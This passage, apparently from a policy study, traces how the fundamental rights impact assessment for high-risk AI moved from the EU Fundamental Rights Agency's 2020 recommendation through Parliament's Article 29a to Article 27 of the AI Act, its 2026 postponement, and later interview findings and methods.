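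The internal market and civil liberties committees sent their report to the plenary on 22 May, and the European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments on 14 June. The new Article 29a required deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first using a high-risk system. This requirement covered the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing, except critical infrastructure. It did not cover AI that counted as high-risk because it was a safety component of a regulated product.

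A deployer would have to describe the purpose of the system, where and for how long it would run, and who was likely to be affected. The deployer would also have to check compliance with fundamental rights law and set out the foreseeable effects on rights, the particular risks for marginalised or vulnerable groups, and any harm to the environment. It would then need a detailed plan for reducing the harm, including arrangements for human oversight, complaints and redress. A deployer that could not produce such a plan would have to refrain from using the system and inform the provider and the national authority.

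Deployers would also have to notify the authority about the assessment and involve representatives of the people affected, such as equality bodies and consumer agencies, which would have six weeks to respond. Small and medium-sized companies could skip this consultation but not the FRIA itself.

| | FRA opinion 2 (2020) | Resolution on criminal law (2021) | Article 29a (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system, in varying depth | Any AI system for police or courts | Listed high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure |
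| Who assesses | Not specified | Not specified | Deployer |
| Repetition | Regular, where appropriate | Periodic independent audits | New assessment if the first no longer holds |
| Publication | As far as possible | As far as possible, before use | Summary, only by public authorities and the largest online platforms |
| If risks cannot be reduced | Not specified | Not specified | No use of the system |

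Article 29a covered fewer systems than opinion 2 and had a narrower publication requirement, but its consequences were stricter, since FRA had not proposed that a failed assessment should prevent a system's use. Opinion 2 also did not propose assessing environmental harm.

Article 29a does not mention FRA, even among the bodies to consult. Its wording is closer to EDRi's. In 2021 EDRi wanted users to publish an assessment "clearly outlining the stated purpose" of a system, and Article 29a begins with "a clear outline of the intended purpose". EDRi's submission also includes the consultation of affected groups. The documents therefore give more reason to credit the campaigners than the agency, though similar phrases can have a common source. Benifei or his colleagues may well have read FRA's report, since he had voted for the AIDA text that listed it.

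### Would a FRIA duplicate the DPIA?

Parliament now had to negotiate with the Council and the Commission. The main objection to Article 29a was the one Commission staff had raised in 2021, that a DPIA would normally be enough. Opponents added that the AI Act already required providers to manage risks and authorities to follow up serious incidents.

The campaigning organisation Avaaz commissioned a reply from the legal consultancy AWO. In *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, Lawrence-Archer (2023) accepts that the two assessments overlap, since both describe the system's purpose, analyse its risks and set out a plan to reduce them. But Lawrence-Archer shares FRA's objection that a DPIA is required only where personal data are processed, and adds examples.

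In one example, a police force uses fully anonymised crime statistics to allocate patrols. If past convictions for minor drug possession draw officers to areas with many ethnic minority residents, the system could contribute to discrimination without any data protection impact assessment. FRA's burglary map worked in a similar way, though it used personal data. In another example, a border agency predicts where unseaworthy boats will appear, using only data about earlier boats, and migrants may drown if the agency tolerates too many missed boats.

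These cases show a gap in data protection law, but the gap matters for Article 29a only if the system also counts as high-risk under the AI Act, which the opinion does not establish case by case. It is doubtful that another example, a railway that varies its fares with demand, would count. A further example, an AI safety component in personal watercraft, does count as high-risk, but as part of a regulated product, so Article 29a would not have required a FRIA for it.

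The opinion also compares the thresholds of the two laws. Software that only schedules job interviews would be high-risk under the AI Act because it is used in recruitment, but it would probably not need a DPIA. The example shows that the duties differ, but it also gives the opponents an argument, since few people's rights depend on an appointment time. FRA's idea of a basic screening would have dealt with such cases quickly, but Parliament had not included one in Article 29a.

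Scholars disagreed about what a DPIA covers when an organisation does carry one out. Lawrence-Archer cites Heleen Janssen, among others, for the view that the GDPR already requires attention to fundamental rights, and Alessandro Mantelero for the view that data protection rules still concentrate on traditional concerns such as consent and limits on the use of data. Official guidance in France, the Netherlands and Ireland mostly dealt with privacy and data security. The Irish examples of risk, for instance, included keeping data for too long but not discrimination by a biased algorithm.

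Organisations do not have to publish their DPIAs, so AWO concedes in its opinion that it cannot prove conclusively what they leave out. It relies on what its client said for the claim that organisations seldom consider other rights. The opinion does not cite FRA's interviews, which had covered this point. Those interviews were not representative, but they were independent of the campaign and were held with people inside the organisations.

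On the duties of providers, Lawrence-Archer argues that the same system can be harmless in one setting and risky in another. A program that estimates problem-solving skills might set the starting level in an online game or sort applicants for government jobs, and only the deployer knows which. This answers the objection well and agrees with what Commission staff had written about context. The rules on incidents apply only after harm occurs, so they cannot replace an assessment beforehand. Parliament had addressed duplication in Article 29a, under which deployers would carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in conjunction with any data protection impact assessment. That would limit the extra work, but the opinion gives no estimate of the cost.

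### The campaign during the negotiations

In autumn 2023, Avaaz addressed the cost of these assessments in a brief for the negotiators, *4 myths busted about Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIAs) for AI*. The brief includes a poll of 800 people in Spain who worked in small and medium-sized companies. About a third were already using or developing AI at work. Of all respondents, 85.2% agreed that the law should require every company to assess the impact on fundamental rights before deploying high-risk AI, and only 12.7% saw no benefit in such an assessment.

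The poll weakens the claim that smaller companies would reject the duty outright. But the respondents worked in these companies and did not necessarily run them or pay for compliance. They also chose the benefits from a list that Avaaz wrote. Among those who supported FRIAs, 47.8% wanted help from the Commission or a regulator, which matches FRA's earlier request for guidance and training.

Avaaz illustrated the harm with publicly documented systems. In Amsterdam, the Top 600 programme had wrongly labelled people as potential criminals. A Croatian employment tool had considered the age of women's children but not men's. Avaaz asserted that a FRIA would have prevented the injustice in Amsterdam, but no one could know that, because the police might have carried out the assessment badly, as some forces in FRA's study had done with their DPIAs.

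The brief refers to the High-Level Expert Group's assessment list and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' toolbox for practical methods, and to AWO for the law. It does not cite FRA. Parliament was the only one of the three institutions to have proposed a FRIA, and as a possible compromise Avaaz suggested limiting the duty to the riskiest uses, such as medicine, policing, security and border control.

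## The assessment duty in the adopted law and later judgements of the report, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, includes a duty in Article 27 to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Parliament had wanted this duty to apply to almost every organisation that used a listed high-risk system, but the adopted version applies mainly to public bodies. In July 2026 the legislators postponed the duty until December 2027. FRA's main recommendation of 2020 is therefore law in a reduced form, but hardly anyone has had to act on it yet.

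### Who has to carry out a FRIA

Whether Article 27 applies depends on both the system and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). The system must be for one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Article 27 does not cover critical infrastructure, although Annex III lists it, or AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

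According to FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. It applies to other companies only if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. The rule on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud. A private employer that uses AI to select job applicants therefore does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but a public employer using the same software does.

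The legal scholar Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, attributes this narrow scope to pressure on Parliament from the other two institutions. The narrow scope also creates an imbalance, because providers must consider fundamental rights for every high-risk system but only some deployers must.

A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Deployers of that system then do not need to carry out a FRIA. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must register it in an EU database. FRA warns that preparatory work can still affect the outcome. For example, software that assesses asylum seekers' language to help establish their country of origin might count as preparatory, but an uncorrected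 error could lead to someone being denied asylum.

### What the deployer has to do

Before using the system, the deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It then sets out the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and the measures it will take if the risks materialise. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. If it considers that any of these elements has changed, it must update the assessment.

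The deployer uses a template from the Commission's AI Office to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the AI Act. Public bodies also enter a summary in the EU's public database of high-risk systems, except in policing, migration, asylum and border control.

Much of the necessary information has to come from the provider, such as how accurate the system is and how well it works for particular groups. Mantelero finds the rules on this too vague and would have preferred a clear duty on providers to disclose their own assessment of the effects on rights.

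In the original Article 27, the FRIA was meant to complement any data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specifies that where a DPIA already meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the deployer may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA.

This reduces the duplication that the Commission objected to in 2021, but the result depends on how good the DPIA is. Referring to a DPIA that leaves out the AI tool, as some police DPIAs in FRA's 2020 study did, would leave the tool's effects on rights unexamined.

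Article 27 omits several elements of Parliament's draft, including a detailed plan for reducing harm and explicit attention to vulnerable groups. It also omits the duty to involve representatives of the people affected, though the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, encourage their involvement. Mantelero calls the loss of detail a mistaken attempt to reduce the burden on deployers. They still have to protect fundamental rights, but the law gives them less guidance on how to do so.

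The wording on measures is ambiguous too. A deployer could read "if the risks materialise" as requiring plans only for complaints and repairs after something has gone wrong. Mantelero argues that a risk materialises earlier, when the deployer designs a specific use of the system, so the deployer has to reduce it before anyone suffers harm. This reading suits the law's preventive purpose but stretches the ordinary meaning of the words. The legislators' examples, internal governance and complaint mechanisms, fit responding to harm at least as well as preventing it.

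Enforcement may also be weak. The AI Act sets EU-wide maximum fines for many infringements, but leaves penalties for breaches of Article 27 to the member states. They can also decide how far to fine public authorities, the main group with this duty. Mantelero sees a risk that some states will exempt these authorities, as Spain did under its data protection law. In 2026 the legislators extended the EU-wide maximum fines to breaches of some duties in the AI supply chain, but not to breaches of Article 27.

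### How Article 27 compares with opinion 2

| | FRA opinion 2 (2020) | Article 27, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Any AI system, in varying depth | Listed high-risk uses, except critical infrastructure |
| Private sector | All companies | Public services, credit scoring, life and health insurance |
| Rights | All fundamental rights | All fundamental rights, with no list of them |
| Timing | Before use | Before first use |
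| Repetition | Regularly, where appropriate | Update when the deployer considers that something has changed |
| Publication | Outcomes and recommendations, as far as possible | Results to the authority; public summary from public bodies, with exceptions |
| Support | Funding, guidelines and training | Template for a questionnaire |

The legislators followed FRA on the timing of the assessment and the range of rights it covers, but not on its scope. They also differed from FRA on repeating the assessment, which matters for systems that become more biased in operation, as in FRA's 2022 simulation. Under Article 27, a deployer that does not check for growing bias may never consider an update necessary.

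Suppose a benefits agency wants to use AI to choose which housing benefit claims its staff should check before payment. The agency is a public body and public benefits are on the list, so it needs a FRIA. It would record that the system scores every new claim and that a high score delays payment. It might identify recent immigrants as an affected group, because their mistakes on an unfamiliar form could look like fraud. It would also describe how staff review flagged claims and how claimants can complain. The agency would then report the results to the authority and register a summary. Under opinion 2 it would do much the same, but it would also repeat the assessment regularly and publish its outcomes and recommendations as far as possible.

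An online retailer that uses AI to decide who sees its adverts has no such duty, because it is a private company and ordinary advertising is not on the list. Under opinion 2, it would at least screen the system. The screening might end quickly for shoe discounts, but if the company advertised flats, it would have to check whether the system kept some groups from seeing the adverts, and a full assessment might follow. Targeted job adverts are a high-risk use under the AI Act, but a private company that places them does not need a FRIA under Article 27.

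The duty would therefore not apply to most of the advertising companies in FRA's 2020 fieldwork, although their interviews had helped to justify it. It would also not apply to hospitals when they use AI that is high-risk only as part of a medical device. The public benefits offices in the study fit Article 27 much better.

### The postponement and the missing template

The rules for listed high-risk systems, including Article 27, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponing Article 27 to 2 December 2027. The European Union said the delay was because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

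Since February 2025, however, police forces have had to carry out a FRIA before using live remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The AI Act allows law enforcement to do this only in exceptional cases. For the other deployers, a FRIA was still voluntary under the AI Act in December 2026.

The new rules apply to systems that were on the market or in service before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system indefinitely without a FRIA, as long as its design did not change significantly. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the benefits agency introduced its system in 2027, its FRIA might not be due until almost ten years after FRA's recommendation.

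*Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, lists August 2030 as the deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. But the regulation gives that date only in its paragraph on systems already on the market. A public body that starts using a newly developed type of system in 2028 must assess it first.

The Commission had also wanted to abolish registration for listed systems that providers judge not to be high-risk. Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council refused and only simplified the procedure. Registration matters for FRIAs because it can show which systems are exempt from the duty on the basis of the provider's own judgement.

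When FRA published its study in December 2025, the AI Office was still developing the FRIA template with the agency's help. In the Digital Omnibus, the legislators again instructed the Office to develop a template, and required that the template allow references to a DPIA. They set no deadline for it, although they set dates in 2027 for some other guidance. FRA's work on the template gives the agency a direct say in how deployers carry out the duty, which it did not have when it made its recommendation in 2020.

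Two other changes affect what a FRIA can achieve. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This gives these bodies a way to examine assessments that are not public. Deployers may also process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they meet strict safeguards. This provision does not require deployers to look for bias, but it removes one obstacle for those that want to.

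### FRA repeats its interviews

In a smaller study, FRA looked again at what organisations do in practice. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, it held 38 interviews about AI in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. Of these, 11 were with providers, 10 with deployers, 5 with organisations that were both, and 12 with experts. FRA also gathered the views of 18 members of the public in short interviews or focus groups.

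None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, as the interviewees of 2020 had. A deployer of a system that searches for information on asylum seekers' countries of origin said that one of the "unspoken premises" was that the system did not compromise the right to asylum. One provider had not written internal guidelines on fundamental rights because customers had shown too little interest.

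FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in 2020, but this did not always change what organisations did. One employer had measured bias by gender and age, which raised awareness but led to no new procedures or policies. Interviewees rarely mentioned other rights. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Many organisations relied on human oversight to reduce risks, although the people overseeing a system can be biased themselves or trust its results too readily.

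The two studies used similar methods, but their samples differ too much to measure a trend.

| | 2020 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with organisations using or developing AI | 91 | 26 |
| Interviews with experts | 10 | 12 |
| Countries | Estonia, Finland, France, Netherlands, Spain | Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden |
| Main fields | Social benefits, predictive policing, health, targeted advertising | Asylum, education, employment, law enforcement, public benefits |
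| Systems | AI in general, loosely defined | Potentially high-risk AI |

Only the Netherlands and Spain appear in both studies, and the fields overlap only in benefits and policing. FRA calls the greater awareness of discrimination a positive trend, but the choice of fields could partly explain the difference, because people who use AI in recruitment have more reason to think about discrimination than people who use it to sell advertising. FRA describes the 2025 findings as a partial picture and does not treat the interviewees as representative.

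The lack of structured assessments is a stronger finding, because one would expect organisations in high-risk fields to be more careful than the broader 2020 group. FRA had also found it hard to recruit interviewees, possibly because of distrust and legal uncertainty, so those who agreed may have been unusually confident about their practices. Even they had no structured method, which suggests that the gap remained wide.

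Four years of reports, voluntary tools and debate had therefore not made FRIAs normal practice among these organisations. This is only weak evidence against opinion 2, since the legal duty did not yet apply during the interviews. The study's research questions covered the classification of systems, the risks to rights and the need for guidance, but not whether anyone had read the 2020 report or changed their practice because of it.

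One interview bears on FRA's earlier idea of screening every system. An expert who helps organisations assess their AI said that many clients asked for a light version of the FRIA even for systems outside the high-risk category. The expert's organisation first establishes what a system does and where, then excludes irrelevant rights. This suggests that screening is workable, but the expert's organisation provides such assessments, and most of its clients presumably already take an interest in the subject.

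Several interviewees wanted a template or questionnaire, and some also asked for training. Two people working on a public benefits system found the FRIA duty unclear and wanted a template explaining what to do. Respondents in law enforcement did not agree that a fundamental rights assessment was necessary. A questionnaire that names the rights people tend to overlook could help, but only if the people filling it in understand what those rights mean.

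FRA's priorities also changed. By 2025, with the law adopted and under pressure for simplification, it was mainly trying to make the existing assessment duty work. It mentioned its earlier demand for mandatory assessments of all AI systems, but none of its seven new opinions called for Article 27 to cover more deployers or systems. FRA focused on clear guidance, a narrow reading of the exemption for preparatory tasks, bias testing and well-funded independent oversight. It still considered an assessment good practice for any AI system.

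### Mantelero on the origins of the FRIA

In 2025, FRA wrote that attention to these assessments had "soared" since its 2020 report and the negotiations on the AI Act. FRA is assessing what followed its own report, and it places the report at the start of this rise in attention without claiming that the report caused it.

Mantelero tells the history differently, crediting the European Parliament with getting the FRIA into the AI Act. The method came from DPIAs and from human rights impact assessments, which companies had used for years. Mantelero credits the Danish Institute for Human Rights with a first AI-specific contribution in 2020.

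Mantelero does not include FRA's 2020 report in this account of the FRIA's origins, but cites it in a footnote among further reading on using risk-based regulation to protect rights. The footnote shows that the report was part of the literature a specialist would know, but Mantelero does not assess its interviews or recommendations there.

Mantelero agrees with FRA that DPIAs rarely deal properly with rights other than data protection. He also argues that when an organisation judges every right in terms of data protection law, it obscures its reasons for accepting an effect on, say, equality.

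### What earlier methods lacked

Three of the methods Mantelero examines came from governments or from work for the Council of Europe. One is Canada's questionnaire for federal authorities, which adds up points for different kinds of risk. By Mantelero's most generous count, effects on fundamental rights account for 20 of 126 possible points, while data management accounts for 44. An authority that earns at least 80% of the points for protective measures may reduce its risk score by 15%. The Canadian government gives no evidence for either figure.

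A single score can also hide a serious problem. If a credit-scoring system protects personal data well but discriminates against women, the good result can offset the bad one, although strong data protection does nothing for the women refused credit. Mantelero therefore wants a separate result for each right.

The Dutch government's method, which EDRi had held up as a precedent in 2022, covers how seriously an algorithm would interfere with a right but not how likely it is to do so. It also weighs rights against the algorithm's effectiveness, as if saving money or time could by itself justify restricting them. A method that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, proposed for the Council of Europe includes likelihood but counts the people affected in absolute numbers. A health system that failed all 5,000 patients with a rare disease would fall into the lowest band for the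 number of people affected.

Mantelero proposes that, for each right, the assessor first estimate likelihood, based on the probability of harm and the share of the relevant group exposed to it. The assessor then estimates severity, based on the gravity of the harm and the effort needed to reverse it. A table combines the two, each rated on four levels from low to very high. For the benefits agency, the relevant group would be the claimants whom the system might treat wrongly, not the whole population. A two-day delay would be less severe than the loss of a home. After adding a safeguard, the agency would assess the same right again to see whether the risk had fallen.

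The levels are labels rather than exact measurements, and experts have to justify them in each case. This avoids the false precision of a points system, but two experts could reach different results for the same agency. Mantelero accepts this dependence on expert judgement and suggests recording how confident the experts are and how much they agree.

FRA took a similar approach in 2025. Its basic steps for an assessment, which draw partly on the 2020 report, include judging how severe and how likely the effects on each right are, but FRA provides no scale. FRA also wants deployers to consider whether they could achieve the same goal without AI, which Article 27 does not require. Mantelero would have them consider this at both the start and the end of the assessment.

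Mantelero is more sceptical of the template than FRA's interviewees. He argues that a questionnaire can help to describe a system and identify the people affected, but cannot replace a judgement about a particular use, and that automating it would make matters worse. The legislators nevertheless kept the option of an automated tool in 2026. One of FRA's interviewees in education wanted to go further, with an AI service that would question the people assessing a system and then produce the assessment. A Dutch pilot supports Mantelero's caution, as FRA reports that some of the government organisations that tried the method had the questionnaire but lacked the expertise to carry out the assessment.
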